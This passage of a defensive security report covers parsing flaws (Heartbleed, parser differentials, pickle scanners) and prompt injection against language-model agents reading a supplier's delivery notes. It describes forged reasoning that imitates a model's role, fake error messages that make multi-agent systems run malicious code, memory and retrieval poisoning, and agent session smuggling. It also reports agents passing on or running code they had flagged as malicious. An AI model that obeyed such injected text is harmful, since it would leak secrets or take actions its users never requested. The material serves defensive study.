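They also estimate that 35 of the 47 OpenSSL vulnerabilities in their survey would not have occurred if the library's design had avoided the seven errors. They attribute 13 mostly to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing invalid input. Most of the 12 they exclude concern cryptography or the timing of simultaneous operations. They made these judgements in hindsight, having just proposed the classification, so 35 may be too high. The programme of the 2021 workshop, published by LangSec, cites a similar figure from the US defence research agency DARPA, that 80% of the issues in a large public database of vulnerabilities involve failures of input validation, though "involve" could cover a great deal.

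### Heartbleed

TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web connections. Its heartbeat extension lets either side check that the other is still there. A heartbeat request has one byte for the message type, two bytes for the length of the payload, the payload itself and at least 16 bytes of random padding. The receiver sends the same payload back.

OpenSSL copied as many bytes as the length field specified, without checking how many had arrived. If an attacker sent a one-byte payload with a length field of 65,535, OpenSSL copied that byte and the 65,534 bytes after it in memory, and sent them all back. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, explains that this memory could contain passwords or the server's private encryption key. According to OpenSSL's *TLS heartbeat read overrun (CVE-2014-0160)* (2014), the bug exposed clients as well as servers, so a hostile supplier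 could have read the memory of a buying agent that connected to it.

*Add heartbeat extension bounds check* (Henson, 2014) repairs the bug mainly with two comparisons. A valid request needs at least 1 + 2 + 16 = 19 bytes, so the program discards anything shorter. It then adds 19 to the stated payload length and discards the request if the total exceeds the number of bytes received. In the example, 20 bytes arrive and the total is 65,554, so the program discards the request. A comment in the code cites the section of the heartbeat standard that had required this all along, a rule OpenSSL's programmers had failed to enforce.

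OpenSSL released the faulty code in March 2012, and Neel Mehta of Google found the bug two years later. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first. Traffic records from four sites showed no sign of attacks before the announcement, but attempts began within 24 hours of it and eventually came from almost 700 sources. All the vulnerable sites among the 500 most popular had repaired their software within two days. Almost two months later, 3% of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable.

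If an attacker had already copied a site's private key, the site needed a new key and a new certificate as well as the software repair, because the attacker could keep using the old key. Of the sites that were still vulnerable 48 hours after the announcement, only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of those kept the old key.

Most of these sites had little use for heartbeats. Ordinary TLS runs on connections that already keep track of whether the other side is present, and the extension was meant mainly for a variant of TLS whose connections don't. But site owners could remove the extension only by recompiling OpenSSL, which was probably more work than installing the repaired version. This is a good reason to leave unused features out of a message format.

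Durumeric and colleagues found vulnerable servers without reading any private memory. They sent requests with no payload, no padding and a stated length of zero. A correct program discards such a request because the padding is missing, but vulnerable versions replied. The supplier can test its own parser similarly by sending it harmless orders that each break one rule and checking whether it accepts any.

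### When two programs read one message differently

Two programs that would each be safe alone can let an attack through if their parsers read the same message differently. This mismatch is called a parser differential. Heartbleed, by contrast, required a fault in only one program.

Sassaman and colleagues describe the problem as one where a sender encodes a message *M* as a signal *E*(*M*), and the receiver decodes it with a function *D*. If *D*(*E*(*M*)) differs from *M*, the receiver acts on something the sender didn't mean. Two programs that decode the same protocol may agree on every message honest users send and differ only on odd ones, so the difference can go unnoticed for years until somebody looks for it.

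This is especially dangerous when one program checks a message and another acts on it. Web browsers rely on certificates in a format called X.509, which link a website's name to an encryption key. To get one, the site's owner sends a request with the name to a certificate authority, a company that checks whether the applicant controls the site and then signs the certificate. Browsers accept the certificate because of the signature.

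Dan Kaminsky, Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson compared the software libraries that authorities and browsers used for this. Momot and colleagues report that the three demonstrated more than 20 differentials. An attacker could submit a name that the authority's software read as an obscure site the attacker owned, but that a browser read as a valuable site such as a bank.

One way to make a certificate authority and a browser read different names from the same certificate is to put a zero byte in the name. Some programs treat that byte as an ordinary character, and others treat it as the end of the text. Suppose the name consists of "bank.example", a zero byte and ".attacker.example". The authority reads the full name, confirms that the applicant owns attacker.example, and signs the certificate. The browser finds a valid signature but stops reading the name at the zero byte, so it accepts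 the attacker's site as the bank's.

The supplier could have the same problem between its own systems. Suppose it accepts orders in JSON, and a hostile buyer includes the quantity twice, first as 1 and then as 999. If the credit check uses the first value and the warehouse uses the last, the buyer gets credit approval for one bearing and receives 999.

### PickleFuzzer

Python's pickle format has no official specification, so the programs that process it define it. Python comes with three such programs. Two of them, one written in Python and a faster one written in C, load a pickle file by running the instructions in it. The third, pickletools, only lists the instructions. The public scanners for malicious machine-learning models rely on pickletools, so any difference between it and the loaders may let a malicious file through.

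*PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) describes the tool that found the 14 discrepancies mentioned earlier. The researchers first had to work out a grammar by studying the three programs. The tool uses this grammar to generate random pickle files of up to 20 instructions and gives each file to all three programs. It records a discrepancy if some of them report an error and others don't. For the two loaders, it also compares what they have stored in memory at the end. Some instructions import other code, so the researchers replaced whatever these would import with harmless stand-ins.

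The method doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, because a disagreement between the programs is enough to report. In a week, the tool generated more than 42 million files that caused disagreements about errors. These and the differences in stored data came down to 13 distinct discrepancies, all of which the tool had found within six minutes. A 12-hour run with larger inputs added one more. The C loader differed from the others in nine of the 14 cases, pickletools in four and the Python loader in one.

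In one of the four discrepancies that could defeat scanners, both loaders accepted whole numbers in hexadecimal (base 16), while pickletools accepted only decimal ones. A scanner called Picklescan therefore stopped with an error when it reached a hexadecimal number, and its summary showed no infected files. Python loaded the same file and ran the attacker's command. The scanner made the mismatch much more harmful by not treating the error as a reason to block the file. If the supplier puts a filter in front of its order program, the filter should reject whatever it can't parse.

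The supplier's grammar already prevents one version of this problem. Some programs read "020" as 20, while others take the leading zero to mean base eight and get 16. The grammar doesn't allow a quantity to begin with zero, so a correct parser rejects "020".

A researcher who hadn't seen the tool's results also spent about 60 hours looking for discrepancies by hand and found 14, ten of which the tool had also found. One of the other four was a security problem with a length field. The C loader accepted lengths above about two billion, while the other programs read them as negative numbers and reported an error. The tool rarely generated such large numbers. It also generated only well-formed files, so it wasn't meant to find disagreements about malformed files, which a hostile buyer would probably try first.

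Cisco reports that its own pickle fuzzer found similar unusual cases in several scanners. By the time *PickleFuzzer* came out, Python's developers had released six fixes. Some discrepancies remained because the developers didn't think the extra checks were worthwhile. Applegate and Kellas add that, without a specification, it was often unclear which program was wrong.

### Whether anyone can prove that two parsers agree

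If the supplier and a buyer each have a written grammar, they can at least ask whether the two grammars allow exactly the same messages. How hard this is to answer depends on the class of language the grammars describe.

Checking whether two grammars match is easy for regular languages. An algorithm runs the two finite-state machines side by side and lists every pair of states they can reach on the same input. If one state in a pair is accepting and the other isn't, the grammars differ, and the path to that pair gives a message that one machine accepts and the other rejects. A machine for the order format needs fewer than 300 states, so the algorithm examines fewer than 90,000 pairs.

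For context-free grammars in general, no algorithm can always answer the question. To see why, take any program P with a fixed input, and imagine a complete record of its run, with the contents of memory after each step until it finishes. Now consider all the strings that are not a correct record of this kind. A stack machine can recognise them, because it only has to guess where the mistake is and then confirm it. The string might begin wrongly, end wrongly, or contain a step that doesn't follow from the one before. (To compare two neighbouring steps with a stack, the record has to write every other step backwards.)

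These strings therefore have a context-free grammar, G. If P never finishes, no correct record exists and G allows every string. If P finishes, G allows every string except the correct record. An algorithm that could determine whether G is equivalent to a grammar that allows every string could also determine whether P finishes, and no algorithm can do that for every program.

The argument depends on guessing where the mistake is, which a deterministic stack machine can't do. The mathematician Géraud Sénizergues proved that an algorithm can decide whether two deterministic context-free grammars are equivalent. Momot and colleagues give this as their main reason for advising designers not to go beyond deterministic context-free languages, though they concede that developers could hardly use the algorithm in practice.

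A simple language also doesn't guarantee that two hand-written parsers will agree, because the theorem is about grammars and a parser in Python or C is a program. An article published by USENIX (2015) points out that most parsers are built on top of a fully general programming language. Rice's theorem therefore applies to them, so no algorithm can determine for every such program whether it accepts exactly the supplier's orders, even though the order format is regular.

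Two parsers may also accept the same messages but produce different results. Suppose one keeps the full item code and the other keeps only its digits. Both accept BRG4417, a bearing, and SCR4417, a screw, so comparing their input languages reveals no difference. But the second parser outputs 4417 for both, which makes the two items indistinguishable.

Avoiding two independent parsers is more practical. The supplier can use one parser for all its programs, as Android eventually did, or generate the parsers from the same grammar if the programs are in different languages. The program that receives an order can also write a new copy from the parsed structure and pass that on, so the warehouse never has to interpret the buyer's original text. These measures don't control what buyers run, but the supplier could give them a machine-readable grammar and a set of valid and invalid orders to test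 with.

### Postel's advice

In 1980, Jon Postel, who edited many of the internet's early standards, advised programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. This was reasonable at the time because specifications were often vague, and a network of programs that rejected every small deviation might never have worked. The supplier also has a commercial reason to follow this advice, since a rejected order may go to a competitor.

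Momot and colleagues blame Postel's principle for decades of vulnerable programs and want developers to be definite about what input they accept. Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus had proposed this change in 2012 as a patch to the principle.

The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises on the internet's long-term design, also criticised Postel's advice in a 2023 document, RFC 9413. Its argument is more about maintenance than security. If receivers tolerate a common mistake, developers have no reason to fix the senders that make it. New programs then have to tolerate the mistake as well, and it eventually becomes part of the protocol even though it isn't in any specification. The board recommends maintaining specifications and fixing faulty programs instead of working around them. Its recommendations aren't binding, and Postel's advice still has defenders.

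The supplier can accommodate its buyers without accepting undefined input. Suppose an important buyer's software writes item codes in lowercase letters. The supplier could add lowercase letters to the grammar, state that they mean the same as capitals, and update every program that reads orders. Momot and colleagues recommend this over silently making an exception in one program, because everyone can then see what the supplier accepts and consider whether it is safe.

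They also warn against correcting invalid input. Suppose the word "rush" in a note makes the courier send an express van, so the supplier's program deletes that word from customers' notes. If a buyer writes "rurushsh", deleting the "rush" in the middle joins the remaining letters into a new "rush". Rejecting the note would be safer. Momot and colleagues think the habit of repairing faulty files explains why attackers used PDF and Flash more than any other formats. The habit also made attacks harder to detect, because checkers couldn't distinguish harmless faults from malicious ones.

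Rejecting orders annoys honest buyers, particularly if they can't find out why. The supplier can reply with a short code from a fixed list, such as one for "quantity out of range". The reply shouldn't repeat the faulty text, because another agent may read that text later.

### Ways to build the parser

A hand-written parser can be very fast, but as the Nginx case shows, other people may find it hard to tell which language it accepts.

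Parser combinators make this easier to see. A combinator library provides small parsers for single characters, and functions that combine them into larger ones. For the order format, the code might look like this, with the definitions of `date`, `note` and a few basic symbols left out:

```
item     = sequence(repeat(3, letter), repeat(4, digit))
quantity = choice(sequence(nonzero, digit, digit),
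                  sequence(nonzero, digit),
                  nonzero)
order    = sequence(item, comma, quantity, comma,
                    date, comma, note, end)
```

This parser is nearly a copy of the grammar, so a reviewer can compare the two line by line. Without `end`, the parser would accept a valid order followed by anything.

Momot and colleagues present Hammer, a library that works this way. Programmers can use it from C, C++ and other languages such as Java, Python and Go. It offers five parsing algorithms for three classes of language. The most general, packrat parsing, tries alternatives in order and keeps the first that succeeds. This is why the code above lists three-digit quantities first. If `nonzero` came first, the parser would read the "2" of "20", find "0" where a comma should be, and reject a valid order. Code that looks like the grammar may therefore define a slightly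 different language.

A supplier that uses a library depends on the library's developers to get the difficult parts right. This is usually a good choice because many people use and examine the same code, but one bug can affect all of them.

Verified parser generators offer stronger assurance. EverParse takes a description of a format and produces C code and a machine-checked proof that the code handles the format correctly. Slides from a 2023 workshop talk, published by LangSec, describe its use in the network virtualisation of Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running several virtual machines on one computer. The slides also list formats such as TLS and the ELF format for programs.

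According to the slides, verification adds no overhead when the code runs. Their example is a function that multiplies a number by nine. The programmer must prove that the result will fit into 32 bits wherever the program calls the function, so the final C code needs no check and contains only the multiplication. The parser still has to compare a length field with the number of bytes received, since nobody can prove in advance what a stranger will send, but the proof would fail if the programmer left out that comparison. The claim comes from EverParse's developers and covers only the overhead of verification, not whether the parsers are as fast as the best hand-written ones.

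*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes a gate, built with EverParse, that decides which requests may pass. A proof shows that its C code agrees with a mathematical definition of the decision for every policy, request and session state. The proof doesn't show that the policy is sensible. It also doesn't cover a small piece of hand-written code that copies the input to where the verified code reads it. If this code copied from the wrong position, the gate would apply the policy correctly to the wrong data. The developers kept it short and simple so that people can inspect it. They also left out some features, such as paths with wildcards, because these would not have fit EverParse's parsing model or would have made the automated proofs impractical.

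CBCL has a similar gap, since its verified parser is separate from the version meant for everyday use. A tool called Crane may help narrow it. Crane turns programs from the proof assistant Rocq, including verified parsers, into C++ that companies can use in large systems. Joomy Korkut of Bloomberg describes the tool in an abstract published by LangSec for the 2026 workshop.

The supplier also has to decide where to put its checks. One parser at the entrance is enough if every order comes through it, but a large program may have dozens of functions that receive data from elsewhere. Smith and Anantharaman argue in *Armor Within* that developers need to secure these internal boundaries too, because vulnerable third-party modules can expose the whole program. They found existing methods either too slow or hard to apply without the source code.

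PAPI, which J Peter Brady and Sean Smith present at the same 2026 workshop, analyses a program's source code to find the smallest set of places that need a parser. It works out which values each function changes, then follows them from function to function. A value that passes through a function unchanged doesn't need another check. For example, the order program might pass a quantity of 999 through its pricing routine unchanged, then through a promotion routine that adds a free bearing. The result, 1,000, is outside the grammar, so the program needs a check after the promotion but not after the pricing. An unchanged value can still become wrong, as a delivery date does if the order waits in a queue for a week. Brady and Smith tested PAPI on two open-source programs, but their abstract gives no measurements of how much time it saves.

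For the order format, a combinator library and a careful review are probably enough. A verified generator makes more sense for code that runs with high privileges and handles strangers' data, as Hyper-V does, or for a format that many companies share.

### Whether memory-safe languages make this unnecessary

Heartbleed and many other famous bugs occurred in C, which lets a program read or write past the end of a piece of memory. *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* (Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues) describes C, C++ and assembly as especially prone to bugs when programs don't validate their input. Languages such as Rust, Java and Python normally check every memory access, so one could argue that the supplier should use one of them and not worry about grammars.

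If OpenSSL's programmers had used a memory-safe language in the ordinary way, trying to copy 65,535 bytes from a one-byte payload would have caused an error, and no private memory would have leaked. But if a program reuses one large buffer for every message, the copy could stay inside that buffer, and the language would allow it even if it included parts of an earlier customer's message.

However, several of the failures in this section had nothing to do with memory. The Android program that verified signatures was written in Java, and Elasticsearch was running on Java's platform when it accepted hostile scripts. Attackers can defeat pickle scanners with files that Python loads without any memory error. In the supplier's case, a memory-safe program could still read the wrong one of two quantities, or book a van before checking the note.

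Sassaman and colleagues write that all the vulnerabilities they discuss could appear in languages with built-in security mechanisms. That claim is too strong if it includes the classic buffer overflow, which memory-safe languages are designed to prevent. But it is right about parser differentials, because two programs can each follow all the rules of their own language and still interpret the same message differently. The supplier should use a memory-safe language where it can, but it will still need the grammar.

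## Handling messages that a language model reads

The order grammar allows a delivery note of up to 200 printable characters. When a language model reads the notes and books the vans, the parser still rejects a note of 5,000 characters. But it accepts both "ring twice" and "the staff discount applies to this order" as valid notes, and what happens next depends on the model.

The supplier can't ban instructions from notes, because delivery notes are supposed to contain them. "Leave the crates with reception and get a signature" is a useful instruction. It differs from the discount note in what it asks for and who should do it, but a buyer can phrase either one in many ways. Nobody can write down a rule that separates the acceptable notes from the others. The halting problem isn't the reason, since there are only finitely many notes of 200 characters.

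Programmers largely solved a similar problem with databases by sending the command and the customer's text separately. The database works out the structure of the command first, so nothing in the text can change it. Language models have no equivalent separation.

### Role confusion

A language model receives the supplier's standing instructions, an employee's request and the buyer's delivery note as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software around the model marks each stretch of text with a role, such as system, user or tool output. The delivery note would be marked as tool output. Developers train models to treat these roles differently, so that a user can give commands while a tool's output only provides information.

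Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that prompt injection works because models infer a text's role mainly from its style, and much less from the markers around it. To test this, they took passages of ordinary web text and put each one inside the markers for five different roles. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the role from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. Since the passages were identical for every role, the probe could distinguish the roles only by how the markers changed the activations.

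The researchers applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. With the correct markers, the probe rated the reasoning passages 85% likely, on average, to be reasoning. The average was 83% when the researchers removed all the markers and 85% when they marked the entire conversation as the user's text. They also tested four open models on 200 real conversations, marking users' messages as tool output. The probe still rated these messages 76% to 88% likely to be user text and at most 20% likely to be tool output.

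An attacker can exploit a language model by imitating a role with more authority. In one experiment, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. A fake user command alone succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts with most models, and in 26% with gpt-oss-20b. When the researchers added text that imitated the model's own reasoning and concluded that the upload was fine, the success rate rose to 56% to 70% for every model.

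The forged reasoning didn't have to make sense. In a separate test of harmful chat requests, absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%). Style mattered far more. When another model rephrased the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the typical style of reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

Attackers can also claim a role. Ye and colleagues framed one command in 212 ways, some of which stated that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group that the probe rated least like user text, and 70% of the time in the group it rated most like user text. A delivery note that claims to come from the sales manager might therefore have much the same effect inside the model as a real message from the manager.

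This is fairly good evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers changed the style and framing themselves and measured the effect on both the probe and the attack. The mechanism explains only part of the outcome, since 30% of attempts failed even in the highest group. The probes covered only open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and larger models may separate roles more clearly.

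Adding warnings to the standing instructions may help less than the supplier hopes. The later system text appeared, the lower the probe scored it as system text, and inserting more system markers did not change this.

### When several agents handle the note

The supplier may divide the work among several agents. One reads notes, another books vans, a third manages customer accounts, and an orchestrator decides which of them acts next. The agent that reads notes can't access the accounts, but a note can influence what that agent reports, and the orchestrator relies on the agents' reports.

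Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, attacked AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for multi-agent systems. The researchers controlled a web page but none of the agents. The page contained a false error message, which led the agents to download and run a program in order to read a file. The program would have given the attacker control of the computer, so the researchers altered the agent that runs code to record the attempt instead.

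The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, though Crew AI worked only with the two OpenAI models. They ran each combination of framework, orchestrator and model 60 times, using three styles of error message and two wordings of the user's request. The attack's success rate ranged from 2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash in MetaGPT to 100% for GPT-4o-mini in one AutoGen set-up. Older injection texts, which simply told an agent what to do, succeeded in at most 1% of runs.

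Triedman and colleagues report average success rates of 45% to 64% for the web attack, but their figures for individual models average 67%, 70% and 77% for the three AutoGen set-ups. They report exactly these higher averages for a different attack, which used a file already on the computer, so they seem to have swapped the two sets of averages. The web attack was probably more successful than the reported averages suggest.

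The false error message worked because it looked like information about the task. An orchestrator has to respond to errors, or it would stop at the first one. In the supplier's system, a hostile note could lead the reading agent to report that it can't process the order until someone moves the customer to staff terms. The orchestrator might then ask the accounts agent, which trusts it, to make the change.

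One agent's refusal is also not enough to stop an attack. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent declined to write the malicious program. The file-browsing agent then wrote its own version and added a comment that it should not be executed, but a third agent executed it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent noted in the code that it was malicious but still reported success to the orchestrator, which told the coding agent to run the code.

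In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) compared more routes into such a system. They built six agents to analyse financial documents: an orchestrator and specialists for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They tried 14 types of attack, each with 50 texts. Two security researchers wrote the first texts by hand, and the team made variants and revised those that failed. They tested every type on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest of the three success rates. They counted an attack as successful if the target agent did something outside its permitted role.

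| Where the attack enters | Success with warnings in the prompt only | With the best single defence | With all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own input | 19% | 8.4% (filtering) | 3.8% |
| Output from tools, such as retrieved documents | 43% | 9.5% (filtering) | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% (signed messages) | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the orchestrator | 28% | 4.5% (anomaly detection) | 3.4% |

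The buyer's note belongs in the second row because it reaches the model as data from outside. The most successful attack in the study placed instructions in retrieved documents and succeeded 48% of the time. Attacks between agents included hiding instructions in an agent's answer (36%) and imitating the format of system messages (34%). The success of such imitation is consistent with models judging a text's role by its appearance. The last row covers attacks that spread the damage, for example by getting the orchestrator to send a task to the wrong agent (32%) or by preventing it from stopping a compromised task (24%).

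These rates would be lower for a typical model, because the study reports the worst of three. All three models date from 2024, so the ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the exact numbers.

The filter checks each message's structure and length, and a classifier looks for text that contains instructions. The supplier's grammar already restricts both structure and length, so the filter would add only the classifier, which wrongly flags 2.3% of messages. If such errors were independent, nearly three in ten tasks with 15 messages would include at least one false alarm. The classifier would have particular trouble with delivery notes, which normally contain instructions.

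A signature alone proves only who sent a message. Paul and Nandy explain that injected instructions can't forge a signature, but if a note misleads the agent that reads it, that agent sends the tainted message itself and signs it correctly. Each message in the study also carried a record of which agents had contributed to it, which could help if the receiver trusted nothing derived from outside text.

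The other two defences monitor communication for unusual patterns and restrict which tools each agent can use. The paper reports an overall success rate of 4.2% with all four defences in place, but the rates in the last row of its table average about 3.2%.

### Instructions that come back later

A hostile note that fails at first can still work later if the model copies it into the supplier's file of remarks about each customer. A copied sentence such as "this customer gets staff prices" then appears as the supplier's own record.

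*Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* describes a demonstration of this by the security company Trail of Bits. One agent visits web pages and can save the user's preferences, and another runs code. A web page contained a "preference" that the browsing agent should pass any code it found to the other agent without asking, and the browsing agent saved it. The user later asked it to visit a page about birds. That page contained malicious code, and the system ran it.

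In another demonstration, the system used a second model to check text from the web for security, but the attacker got around it by putting the instruction in the web address, after the "#" sign, which the check didn't cover. In a third, the code-running agent created a new page, which the browsing agent then visited, so the attack passed back and forth between them. Trail of Bits doesn't report success rates, and the demonstrations show only that such attacks are possible.

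*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and describes one attack that planted entries in an agent's memory just by sending it queries, with a 98.2% success rate. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks that persist across sessions, so the supplier can learn little about the risk to the customer file from a model's good score on them.

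Hostile text in a large archive has no effect until a model reads it. Many agents search their archives by meaning and give the model only the few documents most similar to the question. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, found that these searches never returned ordinary malicious text from 11 collections of documents when users asked natural questions. They then added a short string of tokens to the text, chosen by repeatedly testing candidates against the similarity measure. With the string added, the searches returned the text almost every time, at a cost of as little as $0.21 per question. In a multi-agent system, a single email prepared this way got GPT-4o to send out secret login keys in over 80% of trials.

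The supplier's model reads the note on every order, so a hostile buyer doesn't need this trick. But the supplier shouldn't assume that old notes and emails are harmless just because there are many of them.

### Attacks in the reply

The buying agent is exposed too, because it reads what the supplier's agent sends back. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack called agent session smuggling. It affects agents that remember earlier turns of a conversation, which Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for communication between agents from different companies, allows. An agent sends a normal request to a malicious agent. Before answering, the malicious agent sends extra questions or instructions, and the first agent handles them as part of the task. The expected answer comes at the end and may be all the user sees.

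Unit 42 tested this with a financial assistant that asked a hostile research assistant for market news. The financial assistant used Gemini 2.5 Pro and the hostile one used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to *AIエージェントが暴走するとき* (2025), the Japanese edition of Unit 42's report. In one demonstration, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking follow-up questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the other, the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user hadn't asked for. The user received a proper news summary.

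Unit 42, which sells protection against such attacks, had not seen this one outside its own tests. It stresses that the attack doesn't depend on a flaw in A2A. The hostile agent follows the protocol correctly and exploits the other agent's tendency to cooperate.

Its recommended remedies include signed descriptions of agents, which prevent impersonation but don't stop a trusted agent from turning hostile. It also suggests comparing each message with the original request and ending the conversation if the topic drifts. This could help against the share purchase, but software would have to interpret each message, and a careful attacker may stay close to the topic. Approval through a separate channel, such as a notification on the user's phone, is more reliable because the model can't influence it.

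Companies that only exchange orders can often be stricter and apply a grammar to the conversation as well as to each message. After an order, the supplier's agent may send only a confirmation with a price and a date, or an error code. A small finite-state machine can enforce this. A question about the buyer's budget would then be invalid, however it was worded, but the buyer could no longer negotiate in free text.

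### The model's output as untrusted input

The grammar can restrict what the model does after reading a note, but it can't determine whether the note is honest. *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, by von Hippel and Miyazono, concentrates on such restrictions and points to two features of current systems, structured output and tool use. With structured output, the model writes its answer in a format such as JSON so that another program can use it. With tool use, the model writes a command in a fixed form, and the surrounding software executes it. In both cases, a program parses model output that an attacker may have influenced.

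They criticise developers for adding parsers for such output as the need arises and running them in the same place as the main program. An attacker who can't reach a parser directly might get the model to write something that exploits it. Tools also bring back older attacks. If an agent looks up stock with a tool that runs any database query the model writes, a note could lead to a query that deletes the table. The supplier can avoid this by giving the model a tool that accepts only an item code and puts it into a query that a programmer wrote.

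von Hippel and Miyazono support their account of current practice with a survey of five start-up founders, all backed by the same investor. Four used structured outputs, and one had written a custom parser. The authors themselves call this anecdotal. They also cite traffic data from one company that hosts models, where about 21% of requests involved structured output and 33% involved tool calls. This is better evidence that the features are common, although it covers only that company's customers.

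Their claim that AI security is inherently a problem of formal languages is overstated. A parser can check that the model wrote a valid command to book a van for Tuesday, but not that the customer wanted Tuesday. Their practical advice is still sound, and the supplier can apply it by treating everything the model writes as if a stranger had sent it.

### Removing the note or reducing it to a list

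The strictest remedy is to replace the free text with the menu suggested earlier, which has sixteen standard instructions and a gate code. No model then has to read the note, so prompt injection through it becomes impossible. The supplier should check that buyers don't move their comments to another field that a model reads, such as the company name.

The buyer can still lie in a valid order. It might say that the site has a forklift when it doesn't, and the driver will find out on arrival. It might also request delivery to an unattended yard so that it can later claim the goods never came. Such lies are common in trade, and the supplier can respond by charging for failed deliveries or requiring a signature.

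For some buyers, none of the sixteen instructions will fit. The supplier can let them write a note and have a model translate it into one of the standard instructions. The model has no tools, keeps no memory of earlier orders and receives only that note. Ordinary code then rejects any answer that isn't on the list.

If a hostile note takes over this model completely, the buyer can only choose one of sixteen instructions, which the buyer could do anyway. The buyer could gain more if the model can see secrets. Each choice among sixteen instructions can reveal 4 bits, so if the model could see a 128-bit access key and the order confirmation showed the chosen instruction, a buyer could extract the key with 32 orders.

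The same method protects the customer file. Trail of Bits gives the example of a weather agent that should be able to store only "Fahrenheit" or "Celsius" as the user's preference. Instead of sentences, the supplier's file could contain a few fields with fixed options, such as "prefers mornings". A hostile note might still set the wrong option, which would remain until someone corrected it.

The list of options the model chooses from should include one such as "unclear", which sends the note to an employee. Otherwise the model has to pick an option even when none fits. The employee should see the original note, marked as the buyer's words, because a summary by the model could repeat the attack in a more convincing form.

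### Constraining the output with a grammar

A list of sixteen options is too small for some jobs. The supplier may want the model to extract a gate code, a time window and the number of people available to unload. It can write a small grammar for this output:

```
answer = access "," window "," helpers
access = "gate " digit digit digit digit | "ring" | "reception" | "unclear"
window = "any" | "morning" | "afternoon"
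helpers = digit
```

Many developers describe the required format in the prompt and check the answer afterwards. Von Hippel and Miyazono note that several frameworks for structured output don't guarantee that the answer matches the requested format. A program may then accept a record with an undefined value where a name should be. If the check fails, some programs send the error back to the model so it can try again. As with rejected orders, the error message shouldn't repeat the faulty text.

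A separate program can also apply the grammar while the model writes. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program tracks which grammar rule the answer has reached and excludes every token that can't lead to a valid answer, so the next token comes from the rest. After "gate 44", for example, only tokens that continue the code with digits are possible. Von Hippel and Miyazono credit Willard and Louf with pioneering this technique using pushdown automata.

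Such an answer always follows the grammar if the model finishes it, whatever the note contains. But the constraint can hide the model's uncertainty. Suppose the model gives "unclear" a probability of 90%, "ring" 6% and "reception" 4%, and the grammar doesn't include "unclear". The program divides the remaining probabilities by their total of 10%, so "ring" now has 60% and "reception" 40%. The final answer doesn't show that "unclear" was originally by far the most probable.

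False but well-formed values get through here as well, and there are more of them. A note can make the model report nine helpers or the wrong gate code. The grammar also loses most of its usefulness if it contains a field for arbitrary text. A tool call might be valid JSON but contain the address of the attacker's warehouse. Text fields in the output need the same scrutiny as the original note, particularly if another model reads them.

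Paul and Nandy include a related attack, in which a tool's output format gradually gains new fields that contain instructions. It succeeded in 38% of attempts. A receiver that rejects every field not in its grammar would stop the new fields from reaching the model, but it couldn't stop someone from misusing a text field that the grammar already allows.

### Separating planning from reading

Sometimes the supplier needs an agent that can plan several steps using information from notes. For example, an employee might ask it to arrange tomorrow's deliveries based on what each customer wrote. If one model both reads the notes and chooses the actions, any note can influence any action.

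CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), divides this work between two models. The planning model sees only the employee's request and turns it into a short program. The reading model sees the untrusted text and extracts values from it, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and keeps a record of where each value came from. For one order, the program might look like this:

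```
access = read_note(order.note, allowed = ACCESS_OPTIONS)
if access is UNCLEAR: send_to_staff(order)
else: book_van(order.date, customer.address_on_file, access)
```

The planning model writes these lines before anyone opens the note, so the note can't add a line that changes a price. The van's address comes from the customer's record. The interpreter can also enforce rules about where values come from, such as a rule that nothing from a note may enter the price list. If the planning model mistakenly wrote a line that copied part of the note there, the interpreter would not run it.

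Trail of Bits considers controls of this type the most promising defence against hijacking, but offers no measurements to support this. Its reasoning is convincing for attacks that try to add or redirect actions, provided the interpreter is correct and the rules are sensible.

The buyer still chooses which of the program's branches runs. A deliberately unclear note sends the order to an employee, and a thousand such notes could overwhelm the staff. The reading model may also return a value that is permitted but false. If the program passes a sentence from the note to the driver, the driver may believe whatever the buyer wrote.

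Some useful tasks don't fit this design. For example, an employee may ask the agent to read a complaint and do whatever is necessary to resolve it. The steps depend on the complaint, so the planning model can't write them in advance. The supplier could have the model plan for a few expected types of complaint and leave the others to staff, or accept the risk of letting the model read the complaint.

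### Whether better-trained models can replace these measures

All these remedies make the system less flexible. A menu can't represent a note like "same place as last time, but the old gate is closed", which a good model can understand. If training could make models reliably ignore commands in notes, the supplier would save a lot of work and its customers would get better service.

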